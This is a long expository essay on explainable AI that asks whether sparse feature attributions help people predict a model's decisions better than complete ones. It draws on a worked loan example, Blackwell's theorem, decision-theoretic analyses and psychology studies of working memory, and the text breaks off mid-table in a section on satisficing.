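# Cognitive limits and model explanations: when a simple explanation helps people more than a complete one

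## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. A model here is a function that turns a description of a case into a score or a decision. Many models are too large for anyone to follow step by step, so researchers add an explanation of which inputs, or features, the output depended on. People use these explanations to check whether a model uses unlawful criteria, to find out what they could change to get a different result, and to predict what the model will do with the next case.

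It isn't obvious how much an explanation should contain when people use it for prediction. A complete explanation includes every feature that affects the output. But people can give only so much attention and mental work to one judgement (their cognitive budget), so someone who uses a short explanation correctly may predict better than someone who is confused by a long one. However, the short explanation omits features that affected the output.

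### One refusal, explained twice

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. A clerk has seen an explanation of that decision and wants to predict the model's decision on the next applicant, whose finances are fairly similar. The explanation gives each feature a weight. One version has ten weights, and the other keeps the two largest and sets the rest to zero. The numbers below are made up. Each value is the applicant's distance above or below the bank's average on a common scale, and a total above zero means approval.

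| Feature | Weight, long version | Weight, short version | Next applicant's value | Long-version weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −1.2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.20 |
| Income | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Late payments | −0.3 | 0 | −1.0 | 0.30 |
| Loan amount | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Savings | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| Recent credit enquiries | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
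| Age of oldest account | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Open accounts | −0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.20 |
| Years at address | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

To predict by hand, the clerk multiplies each weight by the applicant's value, adds up the products and compares the total with zero. The total is −1.20 + 0.45 = −0.75 with the short version and −0.65 with the long version. The clerk predicts a refusal either way, because the other eight features together add only 0.10.

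If the applicant's income value rises from 0.5 to 1.3, the short total becomes −0.03, a refusal, and the long total becomes 0.07, an approval. If the ten weights match what the model does, the short version gives the clerk the wrong answer. But the long version helps only a clerk who gets the whole sum right. A clerk who reads the late-payments product as −0.30 instead of +0.30 gets a total of −0.53, which is also a refusal.

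Forward simulation means predicting a model's output for a given input. With $k$ non-zero weights, it takes $k$ multiplications, $k-1$ additions and one comparison, for a total of $2k$ operations. The short version takes 4 operations and the long one takes 20.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) had 1,000 people recruited online run small models by hand, and analysed the 930 who passed a basic addition check and said they had really tried. One model was logistic regression, a weighted sum that ends in a yes or a no, with two, three or five features. Participants filled in a worksheet that had them multiply across, add down, add a constant, convert the total to a number between 0 and 1, and compare it with 0.5. Only 592 of the 930 (64%) got the right answer, and guessing would give 50%. On the crude assumption that everyone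 either completed the sum correctly or flipped a coin, about 27% completed it. The researchers had also planned a ten-feature version but dropped it because pilot participants took too long.

Slack and colleagues also counted operations, and they included finer steps such as memory look-ups, so their counts aren't directly comparable to the 4 and 20 above. People took longer as the count rose for every type of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees, which covered a wider range of counts than the other models.

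Lenders in the United States face this kind of choice whenever they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its commentary on refusal notices, requires them to disclose the principal reasons and adds that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also forbids them to leave out any principal reason, so a lender whose scoring system produced six would have to disclose all six, even if that many didn't help. The commentary gives no evidence for the figure of four, and it addresses applicants who want to know why they were refused, whose needs differ from the clerk's.

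### Properties of an explanation

The clerk's list of weights is a feature attribution. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the term for any method that scores each feature's influence, either on a single prediction or on the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. It shows that 26 existing methods work by simulating the removal of features and recording what changes. The clerk's list explains a single prediction. It describes the model's behaviour around one applicant, and another applicant may get different weights.

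To get a prediction from a list of weights, a reader also needs a rule for using them, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations. One common rule is to reset the unlisted features to some baseline value and run the model again, which a clerk can't do without a computer. The rule a person could plausibly follow is to multiply and add.

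Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) adopted the formulas below in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, which compares these properties in simulation and with people. In the formulas, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $D$ is the number of features and $w$ is the vector of weights that explains $f(x)$.

**Sparsity.** A sparse explanation gives non-zero weight to only a few features. The loss simply counts the non-zero weights:

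$$\text{sparsity loss}(w) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \mathbb{I}(w_d \neq 0)$$

Here $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The long version in the table has a loss of 10 and the short one a loss of 2. This loss measures size as a proxy for effort. Two weights of −1.2 and 0.9 count the same as two weights of −1.1847 and 0.9032, although the second pair is harder to add mentally.

**Faithfulness.** A faithful explanation allows an accurate reconstruction of the model's outputs. To compute the loss, draw inputs $x'$ from some distribution $p$ centred on $x$, find the gap between the model's output and the weighted sum, square it and take the average:

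$$\text{faithfulness loss}(x, w, p) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x'|x)}\left[\left(f(x') - x'^{\top}w\right)^2\right]$$

For yes/no decisions, the loss is the share of nearby inputs on which the model and the thresholded sum disagree. If the two versions of the next applicant are the only nearby inputs, and the ten weights reproduce both of the model's decisions, the long explanation has a loss of 0 and the short one has a loss of 1/2.

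Completeness and faithfulness are different properties. An explanation can include all ten features and still be unfaithful, because a weighted sum is a straight-line approximation and $f$ may curve. An explanation with only two features can be perfectly faithful if the model uses only those two around $x$. Faithfulness also depends on the choice of $p$, since weights that work very close to one applicant may fail for applicants a little further away.

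Other papers use the word faithfulness for different formulas, which makes their results hard to compare. One measure that Subhash and colleagues list resets the top-ranked features to baseline values and records how much the output changes. A large change shows that those features matter but doesn't rule out that others matter too, so a short explanation can score well while omitting something important.

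Faithfulness, as the formula defines it, also doesn't depend on whether the model is right about the world. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of equations that a program had fitted to data. Some of the equations fitted one dataset very badly, accounting for as little as 12% of the variation, yet 90% of the explanation runs on that dataset converged.

The formula also doesn't measure what a person can reconstruct. In the human study *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), lowering the correctness of explanations from 100% to 70% or 55% made participants worse at forward simulation. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well, and several of them named the wrong feature when asked for the rule.

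**Robustness.** A robust explanation changes little when the input changes slightly. The loss is the largest change in the weights per unit of change in the input, among all inputs within a distance $r$:

$$\text{robustness loss}(x, w, r) = \max_{\|x-x'\|\le r} \frac{\|w - w'\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

where $w'$ is the explanation for $x'$. The measure comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. Suppose two applicants lie 0.1 apart, and the explanation for one puts a weight of 1 on income and nothing on savings, while the explanation for the other does the reverse. The weights have moved by $\sqrt{2}$, so the loss is at least 14. Real methods do behave like this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the model's confidence in the breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, and the explanation changed drastically.

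Robustness matters because the clerk applies one applicant's explanation to another. If the second applicant's weights would have been quite different, the sum is useless however carefully the clerk does it. But if a model's behaviour changes quickly from one applicant to the next, its explanations can't be both very stable and very faithful.

An explanation can easily be sparse or robust if it doesn't have to be faithful. Setting all its weights to zero makes it as sparse as possible, and using the same weights for everybody makes it as robust as possible. So Nofshin and colleagues first impose the property they want to study, then look for the most faithful explanation that has it.

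### Three tasks

Which of these properties a person needs depends on the task. In forward simulation, the person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, $f(x)$. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the original output and predicts how it would change if the input changed. In the forbidden-feature task, the person decides whether the output depended on something the model must not use, such as an applicant's gender.

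The second task has changed over the years. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked people what they would have to change to get a desired output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) presented an already altered input and asked for the model's output. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants judged whether a recommendation would change if one input did. Nofshin and colleagues use an easier version in which one feature changes by a set amount $\Delta$ and the correct answer is whether or not the output falls, $\mathbb{I}\{f(x+\Delta) \ge f(x)\}$. A person can get that right from the sign of a single weight, without computing a sum, so success at this version is little evidence of success at the harder ones.

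For a forbidden feature $d$, the correct answer is "yes" when $f(x) \neq f(x \text{ without } d)$. (The formula in Nofshin and colleagues has an equals sign there, which contradicts their own description of the task and is presumably a misprint.)

Forward simulation has its own problem because many explanations directly reveal the output that the person is supposed to predict, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* notes. An attribution for the same input, as in the set-up of Nofshin and colleagues, nearly does the same. If it is faithful, the person can work out the answer by multiplying, adding and comparing. A good score then shows that the person could use the explanation in front of them. The clerk faces a harder test, which is to apply an explanation to a new case.

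It also helps to know how well people would have done with no explanation, because a study that only compares long explanations with short ones can rank them but can't show whether either helps. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which applies counterfactual simulation to language models, includes this baseline. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a changed question first without the explanation and then with it, and the difference is the explanation's effect.

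### A simple model and a simple explanation

"Simple" can describe a small model, or a short explanation, produced after the fact, of a model that may be enormous. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a strict version of the first meaning, in which a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. By this standard, a weighted sum over hundreds of features isn't simple, even though each weight is easy to read.

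A small model can serve as its own explanation. The faithfulness loss is then zero, and any mistake in forward simulation is the person's own. A short explanation of a complicated model adds a second source of error, the gap between the explanation and the model. The clerk's choice depends on a trade-off between the two, because shortening the explanation may reduce the person's mistakes while widening that gap.

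So experiments with small models can't settle the question. The results from Slack and colleagues are good evidence that people soon make mistakes when calculating by hand, but their participants always saw the entire model and never had to predict its output from only part of it. Even if people predict a two-feature model better than an eight-feature model, a two-feature explanation of the eight-feature model might not help them, because the six features left out of the explanation still affect the output.

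A complicated model doesn't always need a long explanation. *Evolving Explanations* measured how much explanation each fitted equation needed before its description was faithful, and found that this amount had a correlation of only 0.28 with the equation's size. The equations were all small (3 to 17 components), and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, so the link may well be stronger among models that vary more in size.

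## Why a reasoner without limits loses nothing from more information

The clerk faces a trade-off only because the clerk makes mistakes. An unlimited reasoner is an idealised user who processes everything shown without error and without spending time or effort. Such a user would add up ten products as reliably as two, and so would have no reason to prefer the short version. A theorem in decision theory establishes this, and any argument for a shorter explanation has to drop one of the theorem's conditions.

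### Scoring a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. A person chooses an action $a$ without knowing the state $s$, which has prior probability $p(s)$. The utility $u(a,s)$ scores each action in each state. The signal $v$ is everything the person sees before choosing, which may include the features, the model's prediction and an explanation.

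Their benchmark is an ideal agent who knows the joint distribution $p(v,s)$, meaning how often each signal occurs together with each state. When a signal arrives, the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Its average score is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s \mid v}\,[u(a,s)]\right]$$

An agent with only the prior has to take the same action every time and scores $R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s)]$. The value of information is the difference, $\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$.

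In this made-up example, the clerk has to predict the bank model's decisions on 300 applicants and sees only each applicant's income band. A correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Income band | Approved | Refused | Best prediction | Number correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 90 | Refusal | 90 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | Approval | 60 |
| High | 80 | 20 | Approval | 80 |

The ideal agent gets 230 of the 300 right, so $R_V$ is about 0.77. The model approves half of the applicants, so $R_\varnothing$ is 0.50, and the income band adds about 0.27.

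### Blackwell's theorem

If the low and middle bands are merged, the agent learns only whether an income is high. The merged group has 70 approvals and 130 refusals. The agent predicts refusal for the whole group, gets 210 right overall, and scores 0.70.

Merging the middle and high bands instead doesn't lower the agent's score, because the agent would predict approval for both anyway. But this result depends on the utility. If wrongly predicting an approval loses the agent a point, it should predict refusal for middle incomes. It then scores 0.63 with three bands and 0.57 with the middle and high bands merged.

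A garbling is any processing of a signal that doesn't consult the state again, such as merging values or adding random noise. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that three statements about two signals are equivalent, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out:

- The coarse signal is a garbling of the fine one.
- Any strategy that is achievable with the coarse signal is also achievable with the fine one.
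- Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the fine signal, whatever the prior and the utility.

Garbling a signal can't help, because someone who has the fine signal can garble it themselves and then do whatever they would have done with the coarse one. More surprisingly, if the coarse signal isn't a garbling of the fine one, there is some decision for which the coarse one is better.

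A list of ten weights with eight deleted is a garbling of the full list, meaning that it can be produced from the full list without any other information. The ideal agent could ignore those eight weights itself, so it never does worse with the full list than with the short one.

### Why explanations add nothing for the ideal agent

Guo and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent who already has the features $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$. An explanation method computes its output $Z$ from those two things. Their Proposition 1 states that the explanation then adds nothing:

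$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The proof applies Blackwell's theorem in both directions. Anyone with the features and the prediction can compute the explanation, and anyone with all three can ignore it, so each signal is a garbling of the other and the two scores must be equal. The proof also covers explanation methods that sample at random, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the state. A corollary is that the prediction itself adds nothing for an agent who has all of the model's inputs.

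In forward simulation, the state is the model's output. An ideal agent who sees all the inputs already knows that output, because the agent knows the joint distribution, which pairs each input with the model's output. The agent therefore scores 1 whether it gets a complete explanation, a sparse one or none.

Guo and colleagues conclude that offering people an explanation "assumes irrationality". They use an ideal agent to calculate the most that any explanation could add. This limit is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the gain from perfect use of the features, and it is the same for every explanation method. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5. On hospital records, the maximum gain was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. An agent who saw only the explanations gained much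 less with all four explanation methods.

### Two agents with limits

If explanations do help people, they must help with something that the ideal agent doesn't need. Guo and colleagues describe two such agents.

The misinformed agent receives a garbled version of the features but is otherwise rational. For example, a clerk who can't tell low incomes from middle ones scores 0.70 instead of 0.77. An explanation that marks which incomes counted against the applicant would restore the distinction. But it helps only if the agent can infer the state from the explanation with less mental work than from the features. Guo and colleagues call this an implicit assumption behind presenting explanations. A list of ten weights may not meet this condition, since it gives the clerk ten more numbers to process.

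The misoptimising agent has the right beliefs but chooses noisily. It follows a softmax rule, taking better actions more often than worse ones but not always the best. An explanation can help this agent judge whether the model's prediction is correct. Guo and colleagues suggest a rule in which the agent follows the prediction with a probability equal to the prediction's chance of being right, and otherwise makes its own noisy choice. If that chance is 90% and the agent would otherwise toss a coin, its score rises from 0.50 to 0.86 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). The rule is itself limited, because always following the prediction would score 0.90.

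That kind of help requires a prediction to check, but in forward simulation the prediction is the answer the person has to work out. The misinformed agent is therefore the better model of the clerk. Neither agent's definition includes the effort of reading the explanation, so the two agents show why an explanation might help but not why a short one might help more.

### Deception and sentiment

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people made judgements with a model's help, and ran an audit with a language model as the reader. In both experiments, the participants judged the texts rather than predicting the model's output, so neither task was forward simulation.

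In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Unaided, they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. The model was right 87% of the time. Participants who saw its prediction were right 61.9% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words were right 72.5% of the time.

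In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had about 100 people per condition judge whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive. They chose the reviews so that the model's accuracy, 84%, was close to that of people working alone. On the beer reviews, unaided participants scored 82%, those who saw the model's prediction and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words behind the prediction scored 88%.

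By the estimates of Guo and colleagues, adding an explanation to the prediction changed accuracy as follows:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Heatmap | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deception | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deception | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four types | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include 0 |
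| Sentiment, beer | Four types | −0.02 to 0.00 | One is wholly below 0 |

Guo and colleagues explain the difference by how much information people's decisions already contained. For deception, decisions made without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the gain that the ideal agent could get from the text, which left plenty for an explanation to add. For sentiment, an ideal agent who knew people's unaided decisions would have gained almost nothing from most of the explanations. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the null result before anyone ran the study.

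This explains where a gain was possible, but the random heatmap makes it doubtful that people got their gain by extracting information. Randomly highlighted words don't indicate whether a review is deceptive, yet highlighting them produced 0.07 of the 0.10 gain. People may simply have deferred to the model more. If they followed it equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, each extra percentage point of following would add 0.74 points of accuracy (0.87 − 0.13). Lai and Tan found that participants followed the model in 78.7% of cases with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one. Under that assumption, the extra deference would add 3.9 points of accuracy, more than the 3-point difference in the table. So deference could explain the real heatmap's advantage over the random one, even if participants understood the reviews no better.

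Deference would also account for the sentiment result, because people gain little by deferring to a model that is about as accurate as they are. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The baselines also differed, because participants in the sentiment task already saw the model's confidence. When Lai and Tan told people the model was about 87% accurate and gave no explanation, people's accuracy reached 74.6%, higher than with the heatmap.

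### A fast reasoner who doesn't know the model

Unlike a person, the ideal agent has unlimited computation and knows the joint distribution. Proposition 1 requires both. A perfectly rational reasoner with unlimited computation can still gain a lot from an explanation if it doesn't know the model.

Suppose a reasoner without limits knows that the bank approves either everyone with above-average income or everyone with above-average savings, and thinks the two rules equally likely. The bank approves an applicant who is above average on both, which fits either rule. The explanation for this decision puts all its weight on income, so the reasoner learns that the bank uses the income rule. The next applicant has above-average income and below-average savings. The explanation raises the reasoner's probability of predicting this decision correctly by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. It helps because the method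 computed it from the features, the prediction and the model, and the reasoner didn't have the model.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows how much explanations can reveal about a model. It studies gradients, which give the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. If the model is a weighted sum, a single gradient contains all its weights. For a neural network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $d$ inputs, the paper's method recovers an equivalent network from about $h \log h$ gradients, while a method using only outputs would need at least on the order of $dh$ queries. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), a copy of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, while a copy made from outputs needed 1,000 of them.

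So people need explanations partly because of ignorance, which thinking faster or more carefully wouldn't fix. But ignorance alone is no reason to shorten an explanation. If the bank's model is a weighted sum, a fast reasoner can predict every future decision from all ten weights but not from only two. Blackwell's theorem still applies to this reasoner, provided it has the right probabilities for the candidate models and knows how each would produce explanations. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent with no such knowledge couldn't judge an explanation at all and could benefit only if the explanation directly contained information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

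### Knowing how a signal arises isn't enough

Publishing the model's code might not remove the ignorance, as Liu (2026) shows in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Liu's decision-maker has a full description of the process that turns states into signals, but doesn't have the probability of each signal in each state. Computing those probabilities can be infeasible.

Assuming P ≠ PP, a standard conjecture in complexity theory, Liu proves that no efficient procedure can always find the best action unless one action is best in every state. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the description. The proof builds a process that encodes a logic problem, which is to decide whether more than half of the possible assignments make a formula true. The correct probabilities fall on one side of the decision boundary if they do and on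 the other side if they don't, so anyone who always chose correctly could also solve the logic problem. The construction needs only two possible signals.

Settling for a good action after every signal, instead of the best one, doesn't help much. Under the stronger but also standard assumption that P ≠ NP, it is also infeasible to guarantee anything better than what a fixed action achieves.

The problem becomes manageable if the decision-maker accepts a small average loss and a small chance of failure, and if there aren't too many possible signals. The decision-maker can then simulate the process many times in each state, count the signals that appear, and choose the action that did best in the sample. A number of simulations proportional to the number of different signals is enough. This favours short explanations, because there are fewer possible ones. If each of ten weights can take five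 values, one of which is zero, there are 9,765,625 possible lists, but only 720 have exactly two non-zero weights.

These worst-case results show that there are processes no efficient reader can work out, though a bank's scoring model may well not be one of them. They also show that unlimited computation and knowledge of the joint distribution can't be cleanly separated, since a reader who has the code may lack only the computation needed to learn the distribution.

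For the same reason, Proposition 1 fails for readers with limited computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute, and under this definition processing a signal can create information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom number generator. A short program produces its output, but the output looks random to any efficient observer without the starting value. Similarly, an explanation may contain only what was already implicit in the features and the code and still give a limited reasoner usable information, because the computer has done the computation.

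*Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) analyses the standard algorithm, in which the number of operations grows exponentially with the number of variables handled together. A table over two yes/no features has 4 rows, and a table over ten has 1,024. The paper's limited reasoner handles fewer variables and uses less of the evidence. It is likely, but not guaranteed, to need fewer operations, because it sometimes has to process a forgotten variable again.

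### When extra information does harm

A reasoner's limits don't by themselves justify giving them less information. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) shows that Blackwell's guarantee holds under many restrictions on how a person may decide, because it requires only that the person could garble the signal first and then act. A rule that decisions must treat two groups alike meets this condition. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work, but the condition suggests checking whether the clerk can reduce the long explanation to the short one. If the clerk can do this by reading the two largest weights and skipping the rest, the long version can do worse only if skipping takes effort or the clerk doesn't skip when that would be better.

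*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example of such harm. A person can take a bet that pays 20 in one state and loses 30 in the other, so it is worth taking when the chance of winning is above 60%. The prior chance is 50%. A detailed signal moves the correct probability to 0%, 62.5% or 87.5%, equally often, and a coarse signal merges the two higher values into 75%. A Bayesian earns 5 on average with either signal. Someone who under-reacts moves only halfway from the prior to the correct probability. With the coarse signal, this person reaches 62.5% when the correct probability is 75%, so they take the bet and also earn 5 on average. With the detailed signal, they reach only 56.25% when the correct probability is 62.5%, so they wrongly decline the bet in that case and earn about 4.58 on average.

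Whitmeyer proves that, among fixed formulas for turning the correct probabilities into a person's beliefs, only Bayes' rule, which leaves them undistorted, ensures both that more information never hurts and that it always helps with at least one decision. The theorem doesn't show that detail hurts in forward simulation, and the loss in the example is only 8%. Whitmeyer also notes that people who under-react never do worse with some information than with none, so a long explanation can be better than no explanation but worse than a short one.

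The effort of attention can have a similar effect, even without any mistakes. In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a teacher who wants a student to answer well, while the student also wants to limit effort. The student may focus on the less useful parts of the material, so the teacher sometimes does better by withholding them. Withholding never helps in their model when there are only two states, and the clerk's question has two answers, approval or refusal. But this result doesn't rule out a benefit from the short version, because the student's effort in the model depends on how much the student learns about the state, while the clerk's depends on how many weights there are to multiply, however little they reveal.

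## What limits a human reader and how models represent it

A clerk reading ten weights can forget some of them, lose track of how features combine, make arithmetic mistakes, run out of time, or settle for a rough answer. A shorter explanation helps much more with some of these problems than with others. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments unrelated to machine learning, so applying it to a list of weights takes some care.

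### Items held in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven chunks for a short time. A chunk is a group of items that a person handles as one unit, such as the letters of a familiar word. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan treats seven as a rough estimate and argues from a wide variety of data that the real limit is three to five chunks, averaging about four. The lower figure applies only when people can't rehearse the items, group them using long-term memory, or refill their memory from another source during recall.

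Longer lists also make people forget which item goes where. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had participants memorise lists of words and then tested them on one word at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. A clerk making this mistake would remember that the weights included −0.3 and 0.2 but attach them to the wrong features. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the data and found that participants could also remember only a limited number of the words themselves in the experiment that repeatedly drew its words from a small pool. A bank's explanations resemble that experiment because they use the same ten features for every applicant.

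Because of chunking, the number of features only roughly measures the load on a reader. An experienced loan officer may group late payments, recent credit enquiries, age of oldest account and open accounts as the applicant's credit history. For the clerk's next applicant, those four features contribute 0.10 in total (0.30 − 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.20). If the explanation gave only that total, the officer would have one number to add instead of four. If it listed the four weights separately, the grouping would make them easier to remember but wouldn't save any multiplication. The count can also understate the load, because a newcomer may have to keep track of the name, sign, size and applicant's value on each line.

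### Variables related at once

A different limit applies when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of others. A reader cannot understand an interaction by considering one feature at a time. For example, extra income might help an applicant only if their debts are low, which is a two-way interaction. If that pattern holds only for applicants without savings, the interaction is three-way.

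In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate in this way. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar graph of fictitious results on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, and participants chose the wording that correctly described the interaction. To separate complexity from the amount of material, the researchers compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems, with about the same number of bars and amount of text on each side.

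Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence fell too, according to a news release from the University of Queensland (2005), so they seem to have noticed the difficulty. The researchers concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process. The participants were experts, so most bank clerks would probably do no better.

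This limit doesn't apply directly to a list of weights, because a weighted sum has no interactions and the clerk can consider one feature at a time. An attribution method therefore replaces a function that may be too complex to grasp with one a person can work through in steps. But the replacement can be less faithful, because no single list of weights can reproduce a five-way interaction for every applicant.

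### Explanations that stay on screen

These results don't necessarily mean that an explanation should have about four features, because people in memory experiments have to recall material that has disappeared, while an explanation usually stays on the screen.

This objection mostly holds for a list of weights. The clerk needs to remember only the running total and the current product, however long the list is. Cowan's own conditions also exclude applying his figure of four here, because the reader can look at the list again at any time.

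Looking again probably doesn't let a person take in more at once, though. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, gave people the same task with long and brief displays. Assuming that a longer display allows more separate acts of attention, they estimated the same average capacity for both. A permanent display would then let the clerk look more times, but not take in more each time. This is enough for a sum, which can be done in steps, but not for an interaction that the clerk has to grasp as a whole. Halford's participants could see the graph while they chose a description, and they still failed with five variables.

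The memory figures also apply more directly to a clerk who reads the explanation of one refusal in the morning and has to apply it from memory to another applicant in the afternoon.

### Arithmetic and time

A permanent display saves the clerk from memorising the weights but not from multiplying them. If a person gets each of the $2k$ operations wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of completing the sum without a slip is

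$$(1-e)^{2k}$$

With an error rate of 5%, this chance is 81% for two features and 36% for ten. Accuracy falls more slowly because many slips don't change the decision.

The experiment by Slack and colleagues suggests that the error rate can be higher than 5%. If about 27% of participants completed the sum, and a typical worksheet had eight steps, the error rate was about 15% per step. This estimate is very rough because some of the others may have given up rather than made a mistake.

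A time limit can restrict the number of features, because each feature adds operations. If each operation takes five seconds and the clerk has one minute per applicant, the clerk can do 12 operations, enough for six features. Unlike the memory limit, this limit depends on the clerk's workload, and a calculator would raise it considerably.

### Forty facts about a horse

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied what happens when experts get more information than they can easily use. He described the study in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, while it was under way. The fullest account of its design is in *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter on intelligence analysis from the Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's in-house research centre.

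Eight expert handicappers, people who predict the results of horse races, each chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables they would most want from a list of 88 that included the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry. They then predicted the top five horses, in order, for 40 past races with the horses' names removed. They did this four times for each race, using 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100% each time.

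The eight handicappers' average accuracy was the same with five variables as with 40. As they got more information, accuracy fell for three of them, rose for two, and didn't change for the other three. Confidence rose steadily for all eight. It matched their accuracy when they had five variables and was too high after that.

Slovic's team also had the handicappers judge races a second time. The handicappers often changed their rankings, and did so more when they had more information, according to the part of the talk that Big Al transcribed for an investment blog (*Study of Horse Handicappers*, 2020).

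The flat average isn't good evidence that extra information overloads experts, although people often cite this study as proof of it. Each handicapper had already picked the five most useful variables, and the other 35 may have added very little. If so, even an unlimited reasoner would have gained almost nothing from them. The individual rises and falls could easily be chance, since one more correct winner in 40 races changes a score by 2.5 percentage points. The growing inconsistency is better evidence of overload, because a reasoner without limits would rank the same horses the same way twice. The handicappers also had to decide for themselves how much each variable mattered, whereas an attribution supplies those weights.

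The result for confidence has more support from other experiments. The Center for the Study of Intelligence also describes a study in which 32 psychologists read a case file in four parts and answered 25 questions about the person after each part. Their confidence rose strongly as they read, but their accuracy hardly improved. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy. They suggest that people don't allow for the cognitive limits that stop them from using the extra information well. In *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who bet real money even earned less when they knew the names of the teams, but still believed that the names helped them.

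Halford's participants, by contrast, became less confident as the problems got harder. Perhaps people notice when they can't solve a problem but not when an extra fact hasn't improved their guess. A clerk reading a long explanation might be in either position. In any case, a reader's confidence doesn't reliably show whether they needed all ten weights.

### Settling for a good-enough reading

People may also stop well before they reach these limits. Satisficing means accepting an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) looked for satisficing among 119 people who work with machine learning. Participants explored a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then answered five multiple-choice questions about the model and its data. In one question, which was close to forward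 simulation, they saw a person's features and the importance of each, and had to identify what the model had predicted and why.

The control group had ordinary programming tools and had to find or write code for any explanation they wanted. Two groups had ready-made charts of the features' influence, and two had interactive tools for exploring the model.

| Group | Minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Reported effort (1–7) |
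|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.65 | 59% | 4.16 |
| Charts, simple additive model | 3.90 | 44% | 3.29 |
| Charts, complex model | 4.63 | 42% | 3.49 |
| Interactive tool, simple additive model | 3.25 | 41% | 4.47 |
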